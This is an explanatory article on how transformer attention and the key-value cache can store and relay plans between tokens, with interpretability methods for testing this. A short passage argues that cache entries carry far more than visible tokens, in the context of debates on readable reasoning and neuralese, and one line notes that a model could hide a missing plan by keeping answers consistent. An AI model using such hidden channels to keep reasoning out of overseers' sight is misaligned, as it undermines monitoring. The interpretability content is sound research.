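# Attention and the key-value cache as the carrier of stored plans in transformer language models

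## What a transformer keeps between one token and the next

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. The model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the end of the text, and predicting again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Language models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder.

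Older networks for text carried a running summary from each token to the next, updating it as they went. A transformer has no such summary, so it is a little puzzling that it can settle on a word well before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a rhyming couplet and given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most probable token at every step. If "rabbit" was already settled when the second line began, the choice had to be stored somewhere while the model wrote the six words in between.

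### From token to prediction

For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The model has just added "starving" to the text and must now predict the next word.

A lookup table, the embedding, first turns the token into a vector, or list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models use as many as tens of thousands. The model also needs a record of word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that depends only on the token's position, while many later models build position into the attention step instead.

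The vector then goes through a stack of layers, six in the original decoder and 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron, and neither part replaces the vector. Each takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back on. Write $x_t^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

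$$\tilde{x}_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, x_t^{\ell-1}), \qquad x_t^{\ell} = \tilde{x}_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde{x}_t^{\ell}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream runs up through the layers at one position, not along the text as its name might suggest. "Starving" and the "a" before it have separate streams, and each starts afresh from the embedding of its own token.

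The multilayer perceptron multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position but takes in only one position's vector at a time. Attention is the only term in the two equations that includes other positions, so anything the residual stream at "starving" contains about carrots, or about the sound of "grab it", got there through attention.

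After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Sampling then selects either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Here it selects "rabbit", which is added to the end of the text. The next step starts at the bottom of the stack with the embedding of "rabbit".

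### Queries, keys and values

Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, eight in the original model. A head has learned matrices that turn residual stream vectors into three kinds of shorter vector:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s.$$

The query $q_t$ belongs to the reading position $t$, where the model is computing. The key $k_s$ and the value $v_s$ belong to a source position $s$, from which the head may copy something. The head compares the query with every key by a dot product, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

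$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Without the restriction to earlier positions, and before the multiplication by $W_O$, Vaswani and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once as

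$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

"Attention Is All You Need" divides the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which may push the softmax to extremes where training barely changes the weights.

Suppose, for example, that a head at "starving" can attend to only three positions, and the scaled dot products are 3 for "it", 1 for "carrot" and 0 for "was". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The vector that the head adds to the residual stream at "starving" is therefore made mostly from the value at "it".

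The key thus determines whether the head attends to a position, the value is what the head copies from it, and the query sets what counts as a match. Elhage and colleagues stress that which position a head takes information from is separate from what it takes from there. If the value at "it" changes and every key stays the same, this head still puts 0.84 of its weight there but copies different content. If only the key changes, the content is still there, but the head may give it little weight.

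The restriction $s \le t$ is the causal mask. During training and prompt processing, the model handles all positions in parallel, so later tokens sit in the same matrices as earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

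More importantly for stored plans, the mask also prevents anything computed at "it" from depending on later words. Once the model has computed the vectors at a position, they stay the same however the text continues.

### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

The key and value vectors of earlier positions never change, so the model can compute them once and keep them. The key-value cache holds these vectors for every earlier position at every layer. A cache entry is the part of the cache for one position.

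*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the key-value cache, divides the work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in parallel, and each attention layer caches the keys and values of every prompt token. In decoding, the model generates one token at a time. At each step, each layer compares the new token's query with all the cached keys, from both the prompt and the tokens generated since, and appends one new key and value per head.

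In the couplet, prefill processes the first line, including the line break, and the vector at the line break yields the first new word, "His". Decoding then runs "His" through the stack to get "hunger", "hunger" to get "was", and so on, until the computation at the position of "starving" yields "rabbit". A choice made at the end of the first line therefore happens during prefill, and any later use of it happens during decoding.

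*PrefillShare* (2026) puts a decoding step in one line:

$$(y, \Delta\mathcal{C}) = \mathcal{F}_\theta(x, \mathcal{C}_{\text{past}}).$$

At each step, the transformer takes the current token $x$ and the existing cache, and produces the next token $y$ and one new cache entry. The weights $\theta$ are the same at every step, so the current token and the cache are all that a step receives from earlier steps.

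The cache is large. Li and colleagues give its size as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$ bytes, for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads of dimension $D$, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values are stored separately. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so at two bytes per number its cache takes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The couplet up to "starving" would take around 7 MiB, while the text itself takes less than 100 bytes. The cache adds no new information, because the same tokens and weights give the same cache. A system that discarded it could rebuild it from the text, but would have to repeat the computation.

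Later positions have only limited access to that work. In his post *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the cache as a series of memory blocks, one per layer, each with one cell per position. When the model processes "starving", layer 10 can read only block 10, even though everything the higher layers worked out at the line break is already in memory. The model can't read block 60 until it reaches layer 60, and then only the remaining layers can use what it finds. A result that takes many layers to compute at one position is therefore available only to the late layers at the next.

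The restriction exists to speed up training. Layer 10 at one position never needs the output of layer 60 at another, so the model can process a whole text at once, one layer after the next. Processing it token by token gives the same result.

### The contrast with a recurrent network

A recurrent network, the older design, keeps a running summary in a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of fixed size. It computes each new state from the previous one and the current input: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. State space models, a newer family, also keep a running state. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* gives their update as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept and $B_t$ controls how the new token is added.

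A model's persistent state is whatever it carries from processing one token to processing the next. In a recurrent network this is the hidden state, which every step overwrites. If a recurrent network chose "rabbit" at the line break, that choice would have to survive six updates, one for each word from "His" to "starving", in a vector that also had to keep track of grammar, topic and everything else. If any update erased the choice, the network would have no older copy to go back to.

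In a transformer, the persistent state is the cache, which only grows. The entry for the line break doesn't change between when the model computes "His" and when it computes the last word, and an attention head at "starving" can read it directly. The drawback is memory use. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* points out that a transformer's memory grows linearly with the number of tokens it generates, while a state space model compresses its input into a fixed-size state.

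### Two ways to arrive at "rabbit"

The second line of the couplet has to make sense and rhyme, and a model could achieve this in two different ways.

The model could leave the rhyme until the last word. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" as a sensible description of someone who grabs a carrot, then choose "rabbit" because it fits the meaning and rhymes with "grab it". The Anthropic researchers expected to find this. According to the company's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

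"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model writes a rhyming couplet, the vectors at the end of the first line already represent "rabbit" as a likely ending for the second. The model then writes a second line that leads to that word.

The finished poem is the same whether the model chose the rhyme early or late, so reading it can't show which happened. Both versions also rely on attention to the first line. In the late version, a head at "starving" has to fetch the sound of "grab it", and in the early version, something has to fetch the decision made at the line break. Altering the vectors at the line break can distinguish the two. This can change the ending of the line if the model had already chosen "rabbit" there, but should make little difference if the model looked for a rhyme only at "starving" and fetched the sound from "grab it".

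The early version involves a plan, which is an internal representation that exists before the model produces a word, or a property such as a rhyme sound, and causes the model to produce it later. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms the representation at an earlier position, and this representation determines a later output. In the couplet, this means arriving at "rabbit" at the end of line one. In backward planning, the model uses the representation to choose the words that lead up to the planned output. "Like a starving" sets up a comparison with an animal, and "rabbit" completes it. A line ending in "habit" needs different words before it, and the model did write different ones when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break.

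That definition includes the word "causes" because being able to predict a future word from a model's internal vectors isn't enough to show planning. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to make such predictions, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test without planning. They require that the representation cause the later word, and that the word be more than one token ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, likewise distinguish rhyme information that is merely present at the line break from information that the model goes on to use.

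Hanna and Ameisen also count a representation of a future word as planning only if it influences the words before that one, as well as the future word itself. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation of "Austin" hasn't affected the words leading up to it. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, a model has to represent "accountant" already in order to write "an" and not "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the representation to influence the earlier words.

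That seems a reasonable way to use the word "planning", but forward planning alone raises the question of storage. A model that chose "rabbit" at the line break, and then wrote a line that any rhyme could have finished, would still have had to carry the choice across six words. With backward planning, the computation that produces "like" also depends on the choice.

The model therefore starts at "starving" with that word's embedding and can read from the cache. The word "rabbit" has not yet appeared in the text. If the model chose it at the line break, six tokens earlier, how does that choice reach the position where the model computes the last word?

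## Why a stored plan can reach later tokens only through attention

If the model chose "rabbit" at the line break, that choice can affect the computation at "starving" only through attention, unless the words in between reveal it. To show this, we can list every input to the computation at "starving" and rule out those that could not depend on something the model worked out six tokens earlier.

### The argument

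It puts together four facts about how a decoder generates text.

1. The weights stay the same throughout generation, so nothing about this particular poem ends up there.
2. Only attention brings in other positions.
3. The causal mask keeps "His" and "hunger" from changing the vectors at the line break.
4. Sampling passes on a token and nothing else. The final vector at the line break may represent a great deal, but the next step receives only the word "His".

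An internal result from the line break can therefore affect the computation at "starving" in two ways. Attention heads can read keys and values that the model computed from it, either directly or through a relay position that reads the result and stores it again. The result can also influence which words the model writes, and the model then reads those words as input. This second way also depends mostly on attention, because by the time the model reaches "starving", the words "His" and "hunger" are at earlier positions, and only "starving" is the direct input at the current position.

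### The cache as a state

Write $S_t$ for the cache of a model with $L$ layers after $t$ tokens, and $w_{t+1}$ for the next token. Then

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, w_{t+1}).$$

This repeats the decoding step but omits the predicted word. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes decoding in the same form and calls the cache the model's memory state.

$F$ appends new entries without changing old ones. This needs a proof because the model processes all positions together in prefill, so it isn't obvious that the entry for the line break is the same with or without later words. We show by induction over layers that, for every position $s \le t$ and every layer $\ell$, the vector $x_s^\ell$ is the same for the text $w_1 \dots w_t$ as for the longer text $w_1 \dots w_t w_{t+1}$.

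At layer 0, $x_s^0$ is the embedding of $w_s$, perhaps with a vector for its position added. Neither involves $w_{t+1}$.

Suppose the claim holds after layer $\ell-1$. The keys and values at layer $\ell$ are $k_u^\ell = W_K^\ell x_u^{\ell-1}$ and $v_u^\ell = W_V^\ell x_u^{\ell-1}$, so they are unchanged for every $u \le t$, and so is the query $q_s^\ell$. A head at position $s$ adds up the values at positions $u \le s$, with weights that depend only on $q_s^\ell$ and the keys at those same positions. The new token is at position $t+1 > s$, so the mask excludes it from both the sum and the weights. The remaining terms are unchanged, so attention adds the same vector as before. The perceptron's only input is the vector at position $s$, so it adds the same vector too. Hence $x_s^\ell$ is unchanged, and the argument repeats up to layer $L$. Adding tokens one at a time extends the result to any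 continuation.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, uses matrices to prove that adding a token leaves the vectors of earlier tokens unchanged, and calls this property causal prefix invariance. The proof requires the causal mask and position information that depends only on a token's index. The result does not hold for the encoder of the original translation model, where every position attends in both directions and a new word can change all the earlier vectors.

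The equality holds well in practice. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) precomputed the cache for some reference passages, loaded it into the model, and supplied only a question. In a second condition, the model received the passages and question together as text. The outcomes matched on all 700 questions, 500 of them with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points when Pustovit built the cache without the formatting tokens that normally surround such passages. This drop is consistent with the proof, because leaving out those tokens changes the text.

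### What each layer can read

Each layer can read only its own block of the cache, and the keys and values in layer $\ell$'s block are computed from $x^{\ell-1}$, the output of the layer below. Whatever layer $\ell$ adds at one position therefore first enters the cache at layer $\ell+1$, and only layers $\ell+1$ and up can use it at later positions. The last layer's output never enters the cache, because no layer above computes keys and values from it. It goes to the unembedding and can affect later positions only through the sampled token.

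Take an imaginary model with four layers, and suppose it does the following at the line break.

| Layer | What it adds at the line break | First layer that can read this at later positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sound of "grab it" | 2 |
| 2 | Candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit" | 3 |
| 3 | The choice of "rabbit" | 4 |
| 4 | A high score for "His" as the next word | None |

At "starving", a head in layer 4 can fetch the choice. Only that layer's perceptron can then process it, but this may be enough, because the model only has to raise the score of a word it has already picked. Backward planning is harder. To write "like" because "rabbit" is coming, the model must use that same perceptron to get from the planned word to a suitable next word. If choosing "rabbit" had taken one more layer, the choice would have been part of layer 4's output, where no later position could have read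 it, and its only trace would have been the word "His".

Reading a more distant token doesn't require more layers. A head at "starving" can read the line break as directly as a head at "His" can, and so could a head sixty words later. Relaying content through intermediate tokens does require more layers, because each read moves the content up by at least one layer. In a model with $L$ layers, content that layer $\ell$ adds can therefore go through at most $L-\ell$ reads in a row. In the four-layer model, "starving" has to read the choice straight from the line break, since a relay through "hunger" would need a fifth layer. The candidate rhymes can go through one relay, with "hunger" reading them in layer 3 and "starving" reading them from "hunger" in layer 4.

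Real models have dozens of layers, so information can pass through many intermediate positions, and the rule rarely determines which position a later token reads from. It does imply a prediction about layers, which experimenters can test by replacing cache entries one layer at a time.

### Why an updated state runs out of layers

The depth rule is much more limiting when the stored content has to change with every token than when the model makes a plan once and leaves it alone. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) works through the case of changing content. Let $z_t$ be a state that the model is tracking, such as the position of a piece on a board, with $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, w_t)$. If layer 5 produces $z_{t-1}$ at one position, the next position can't read it before layer 6, so $z_t$ appears at layer 6 or higher, $z_{t+1}$ at layer 7 or higher, and so on.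 Eventually the state reaches the top layer, and later positions can no longer read it.

Trouble can start long before that, because lower layers cannot use a state computed in the layers above them. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Earlier work had found that in such a text, Gemma2-9B's lower layers leave "bank" ambiguous and its upper layers resolve it to a river bank. The lower layers then process later words without that result. Gemini 2.5 Flash first advised on footwear for a river bank, and then answered that Fred was highly likely to find an ATM there. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

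Six years earlier, Fan, Lavril and colleagues had described the problem and measured it on small models in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). In one task, the model had to follow a walker on a grid through 100 random moves and turns. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a modified one, in which every layer could read a blend of all layers' outputs at earlier positions, reached 100%. In a second task, the model had to track three variables in a simple program. The standard model scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from 4 layers to 8 raised its score to only 47.4%.

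A model can sometimes get the result of many updates without doing them in order, and Mozer and colleagues don't claim that every updated state must move up one layer per token. To find whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a model can combine neighboring pairs in one layer, then pairs of pairs in the next, and finish 1,024 digits in 10 layers. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) proves a lower bound that is also logarithmic. If each attention layer can look one step along a chain of $d$ dependent updates, the model needs at least $\lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$ layers, or 7 for a chain of 100. Training isn't guaranteed to produce such a shortcut where one exists, and in the grid task it evidently didn't produce a reliable one.

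A model can also write the state out as text. The written token enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it. This is one reason models that reason in writing before they answer do better on long problems. Some recurrent designs, such as the one in *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), get the same benefit without the text by feeding a middle layer's output back in at the next token.

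The limit on updates affects a stored plan only if the plan's content changes. "Rabbit", once chosen, only has to stay available until the end of the line. This is an example of the latch problem, an old test for recurrent networks that Mozer and colleagues mention, in which a network must retain one early piece of information across a long gap. The problem was hard enough to motivate new network designs in the 1990s, but it is trivial for a transformer because an attention head can look the information up where it first appeared. A plan that the model revised after each word, building each version on the previous one, would climb through the layers like any other updated state.

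### How much a token and a cache entry can carry

The two routes out of a position differ enormously in size. The vocabulary of the Qwen3 models has 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and picking out one of them takes $\log_2 151{,}669 \approx 17.2$ bits. The configuration file that Qwen publishes for the 4-billion-parameter version lists 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so the cache entry for one position, over all layers, holds

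$$36 \times 2 \times 8 \times 128 = 73{,}728$$

numbers. At 16 bits each that is about 1.2 million bits, nearly 70,000 times what the token can carry.

People who discuss whether AI systems will keep reasoning in readable text often make a similar comparison, but leave out the cache. The Alignment Forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which compares the 16.6 bits in a token from a 100,000-word vocabulary with the thousands of numbers in a residual stream. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says information is lost in two steps, first when the model squeezes the residual stream into a distribution over tokens, and then when sampling reduces that distribution to one token. This is accurate for the last layer's output but misleading as an account of everything that reaches the next step, because the lower layers'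 results are still in the cache, where the next token's attention heads can read them.

The figure of 1.2 million bits is the entry's storage capacity. The model computes the entry from the tokens so far, so the entry can't distinguish more cases than those tokens do. With one token per word, the carrot line and its line break make ten tokens, which carry at most 172 bits. Leaving aside any earlier instructions, that is also the most information about the text that the entry at the line break can hold. The rest of the space holds the results of processing, such as sounds, meanings and perhaps a chosen rhyme, in a form that later heads can use without working them out again.

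A single emitted token could carry the planned rhyme, since one bit is enough to choose between "rabbit" and "habit" and a token can name any word in the vocabulary. But the emitted tokens also have to form the poem. "His" is a fine first word for a line ending in either rhyme, so it gives little information about which one is coming. A model that writes notes before its answer can avoid this problem by putting "rabbit" in the notes.

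### Is the cache a state, or only saved work?

Researchers describe the cache in two ways that seem to conflict. One is as a way to save time. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the cache entirely redundant. In its tests, six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters each generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it, when everything was recomputed at each step. The models always chose the most probable token. People who hold this view sometimes add that the model forgets everything between tokens and rereads the whole text each time.

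The other description treats the cache as memory. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) shows that a decoder's equations are those of a recurrent network whose hidden state gains one row per token. Pakniyat argues that the cache is an internal state in the sense of control theory, not merely an optimization, because the cache and the next token are enough to compute the next output and the next cache.

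These positions are compatible because they use "state" for different things. The cache determines the future as Pakniyat describes, but so does the text. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pakniyat treats the text as the state of a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Pakniyat overstates the case in calling the cache a minimal summary of the past, since the list of tokens also determines the future and takes only 17 bits per position. Qasim and colleagues are right that someone who has the text and the weights learns nothing new from the cache.

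Later tokens still depend on earlier internal results when the cache is rebuilt from the text. Suppose the serving software deletes the cache just before "starving" and rebuilds it by running the four-layer model over the first line again. At the line break, layer 3 again selects "rabbit", and layer 4 again makes a key and a value from that result. The head at "starving" then reads them, so the plan is still computed at the line break rather than at "starving". Oren and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to models that run without a cache. Saving the vectors affects speed, but it doesn't change whether a later position uses what the model computed at an earlier one, which is what matters for stored plans.

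The cache stops being a function of the visible text alone when someone removes tokens from the text but keeps cache entries that the model computed while those tokens were there. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each. The software then deletes the block and its cache entries but keeps the summary's entries, which the model computed with the block still in view. For one such model, based on Qwen3-8B, they compared normal operation with a version that discarded the cache after every summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. The visible text is identical at that point, so recomputing the cache would change nothing if it depended only on that text. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 66.1% with the original entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones.

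Some of that drop may come from unfamiliarity, because in training the model had only used summary entries computed while the block was visible. A second experiment shows that the entries do hold something extra. Kontonis and colleagues put a random five-digit code into a block whose summary was unrelated to the code, and trained a small network to predict the digits from the summary's keys and values. It got 60 to 70% of them right, compared with 10% for chance. From the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was removed, the network still got 26.7% right with Qwen3-8B, although the digits could have reached that summary only through the cache entries of surviving tokens. From the summary before the block, it did no better than chance. For the later summary, accuracy was 26.5% in the last layer and 10.8%, close to chance, in the fourth. This fits the depth rule, since content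 that has gone through two reads tends to be in higher layers.

More ordinary systems can end up in the same situation. Oren and colleagues also propose shrinking the cache by dropping whichever token currently gets the least attention. In their tests, a model using an eighth of the cache predicted the text of books almost as well as the full model. The surviving entries were computed while the dropped tokens were still present and may have kept some of their information, though a simpler explanation is that most old tokens hardly matter.

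Experimenters can test what a cache entry does by changing it while leaving the text as it is. Pustovit took cached values from examples of careful and careless code and added the difference between them to the cached values of a new prompt, leaving the keys unchanged. Qwen3-8B's score on a nine-point scale for defensive programming rose from 0.60 to 1.93. Putting the examples in the prompt instead raised it to 3.67. Pustovit points out that no text would have produced the edited cache, but the model can still continue from it.

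### What the argument leaves open

If something the model worked out at the line break affects the last word, and the words in between don't account for the effect, then that information reached the last word through attention. So far this conclusion is only conditional, and it would hold even for a model that never plans.

Mozer and colleagues give an example of a model lacking a plan that people might assume it has. They asked Gemini 3 in its fast mode to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The cache could have stored a number from the first turn, and attention could have retrieved it at every later turn. The model apparently never chose one, though a careful model could have hidden this by making each answer agree with the earlier ones.

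Recomputation also uses attention, so a route through attention doesn't show that the plan was stored. At "starving", a head in layer 1 can read the words "grab" and "it" directly. Layer 2 can then find the candidate rhymes and layer 3 can pick "rabbit", just as they did at the line break. In this toy model, recomputing is even faster than retrieval, because it produces the word after layer 3, while a head can't fetch the stored choice before layer 4. The depth rule is therefore no reason to store the choice. If storing it has an advantage, it is probably that the lower layers at "starving" are free for other work.

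A model's consistency in working toward "rabbit" over six words doesn't show that it has stored that choice, either. The only randomness in generation comes from sampling tokens, and everything inside the model follows from the text and the weights. A model that recomputed its rhyme at every word would therefore probably arrive at "rabbit" each time, unless the words it had added pointed to something else.

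Blocking all attention from "starving" to the first line would therefore prove very little, because the rhyme would suffer whether or not the model had stored a plan. Blocking attention to the line break alone is more informative, but even if the last word then changes, the cache entry at the line break might contain only the sound that the line has to end on, and not the word "rabbit".

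## How attention knockout, path patching and cache replacement work

Three kinds of experiment can test whether the couplet's last word depends on something stored at the line break. Attention knockout prevents chosen positions from attending to others. Cache replacement lets them attend as usual, but replaces what a position has stored with what it stored in a different run. Path patching sends a change down one route through the model and holds other routes fixed.

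Researchers often say only that they "ablated" attention to a token. This could mean any of several operations, which give different results even in a very small example.

### Cutting off a source position

Attention knockout comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who used it to study how models retrieve facts. Write $z_{t,s} = q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}$ for the score that a head at reading position $t$ gives to source position $s$. The procedure is:

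1. Choose the reading positions, the source positions and a range of layers.
2. In every head of those layers, set $z_{t,s} = -\infty$ for each chosen pair.
3. Run the rest of the model normally and measure how the output changes.

This is the causal mask's own trick, applied to an earlier position. The source gets no weight, and the softmax scales up the other weights until they add to 1 again. If $o_t = \sum_s \alpha_{t,s} v_s$ is what the head collected before the block, afterwards it collects

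$$o_t' = \frac{o_t - \alpha_{t,s} v_s}{1 - \alpha_{t,s}}.$$

Suppose a head can attend to three sources with scores 2, 1 and 0, whose values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 4. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is 7.01. The table shows the results of four ways of trying to remove the first source.

| Operation on the first source | Weights on the three sources | Output |
|---|---|---|
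| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 7.01 |
| Mask its score with minus infinity | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Set its key and value to zero | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Set its value alone to zero | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Move its weight to the third source | 0, 0.24, 0.76 | 3.02 |

The 10 is gone in all four cases, but the results differ by a factor of more than eight. Masking shows what the head would output if the source weren't there, with the remaining sources weighted three times as strongly. Zeroing the value leaves the attention pattern unchanged and subtracts exactly what the source contributed, $o_t' = o_t - \alpha_{t,s} v_s$. Geva and colleagues remark that zeroing values blocks information in effectively the same way as their knockout. This is true of the source's own content, but the rest of the head's output differs.

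Zeroing the key as well is harder to interpret. A zero key gives a score of 0, and $e^0 = 1$, so the head still gives weight to an empty entry. If the other scores were negative, the empty entry could receive more attention than the original did. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried zeroing keys, values and both in nine models, to make them favor an updated fact over an outdated one. No version worked in every model without damaging unrelated answers too much.

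Moving the weight to another position $b$ gives $o_t' = o_t + \alpha_{t,s}(v_b - v_s)$, so the result depends on what is stored at $b$. The third source is a poor choice because it has content of its own. Experimenters usually choose the first token of the text, as Hanna and Ameisen did when they redirected five heads that had been attending to the end of a couplet's first line. The causal mask keeps the first token from attending to any other, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, so it can't contain anything about the poem. Models also tend to put a lot of attention there, a pattern called an attention sink, which *BOS Summary* (2026) describes as independent of content. A head that sends its spare weight to the first token is therefore in a fairly ordinary state. If the value there were exactly zero, the result would be 0.36, the same as zeroing the source's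 value.

Another variant replaces all of a head's weights with equal ones, which in the example gives $14/3 \approx 4.67$. This tests whether the head needs to weight some positions more than others. The head can still read the first source, now with a weight of $1/3$, so the variant doesn't block anything. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies it to random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer.

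### What the first knockouts found

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model had answered correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, mostly when the block covered middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the question apparently reaches the last position first, followed by information about the subject.

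A knockout doesn't show whether the last position reads the name "Beats Music" or information the model has already computed about it. To test this, Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers early-layer versions of the subject's vectors, from before most of the processing. This reduced the rate at which an attention layer's output pointed to the correct answer by up to 50%, so the last position uses results that the model computed at the subject. In GPT-2, most of that computation happens in the early perceptrons at the subject's last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than the perceptrons at that position.

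This is a clear case of a later position reading a stored result when it could have read only the words. It is not planning, because the answer is the next token.

### Copying cache entries from another run

A knockout removes a source's content along with everything else about it. Cache replacement is more specific because it changes one thing to another:

1. Run the model on a donor text and save its cache.
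2. Run it on the recipient text up to the point of interest.
3. At chosen positions and layers, overwrite the recipient's keys, values or both: $k_s^{\ell} \leftarrow k_s^{\ell,\text{donor}}$ and $v_s^{\ell} \leftarrow v_s^{\ell,\text{donor}}$.
4. Continue the recipient run and see whether its output moves toward the donor's.

In the three-source example, suppose the first source has a score of 1 and a value of 2 in the donor run. Copying only the value gives a head output of 1.69, copying only the key gives 4.84, and copying both gives 1.47. The separate changes of 5.32 and 2.17 add up to 7.49, while the joint change is 5.55, because the head multiplies the value by a weight that depends on the key. Percentages for keys and values therefore needn't add to 100.

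Many models also encode position in the keys. In these models, donor and recipient entries must be at the same position, or the experimenter must adjust the keys, as Zhou and colleagues did when they removed some entries and closed the gaps.

Most published patching experiments replace the residual stream instead. Overwriting $x_s^{\ell}$ changes the cache entry from layer $\ell+1$ up. Hanna and Ameisen overwrote the last prompt token at all layers. Their prompts asked for a sentence introducing a new animal into a story, and the replacement vectors came from a donor prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the donor's animal, although in some of the models a trained classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the same vectors. Overwriting every layer also makes the first generated word always the donor's, and that word could carry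 some information itself. Copying only cache entries avoids this.

To compare such experiments, researchers put the result on a scale. For a score $m$, such as the difference between the logits (the scores before the softmax) of two possible words,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}} \times 100\%.$$

A recovery of 0% means that the copied entries made no difference, and 100% means that the output matched the donor's.

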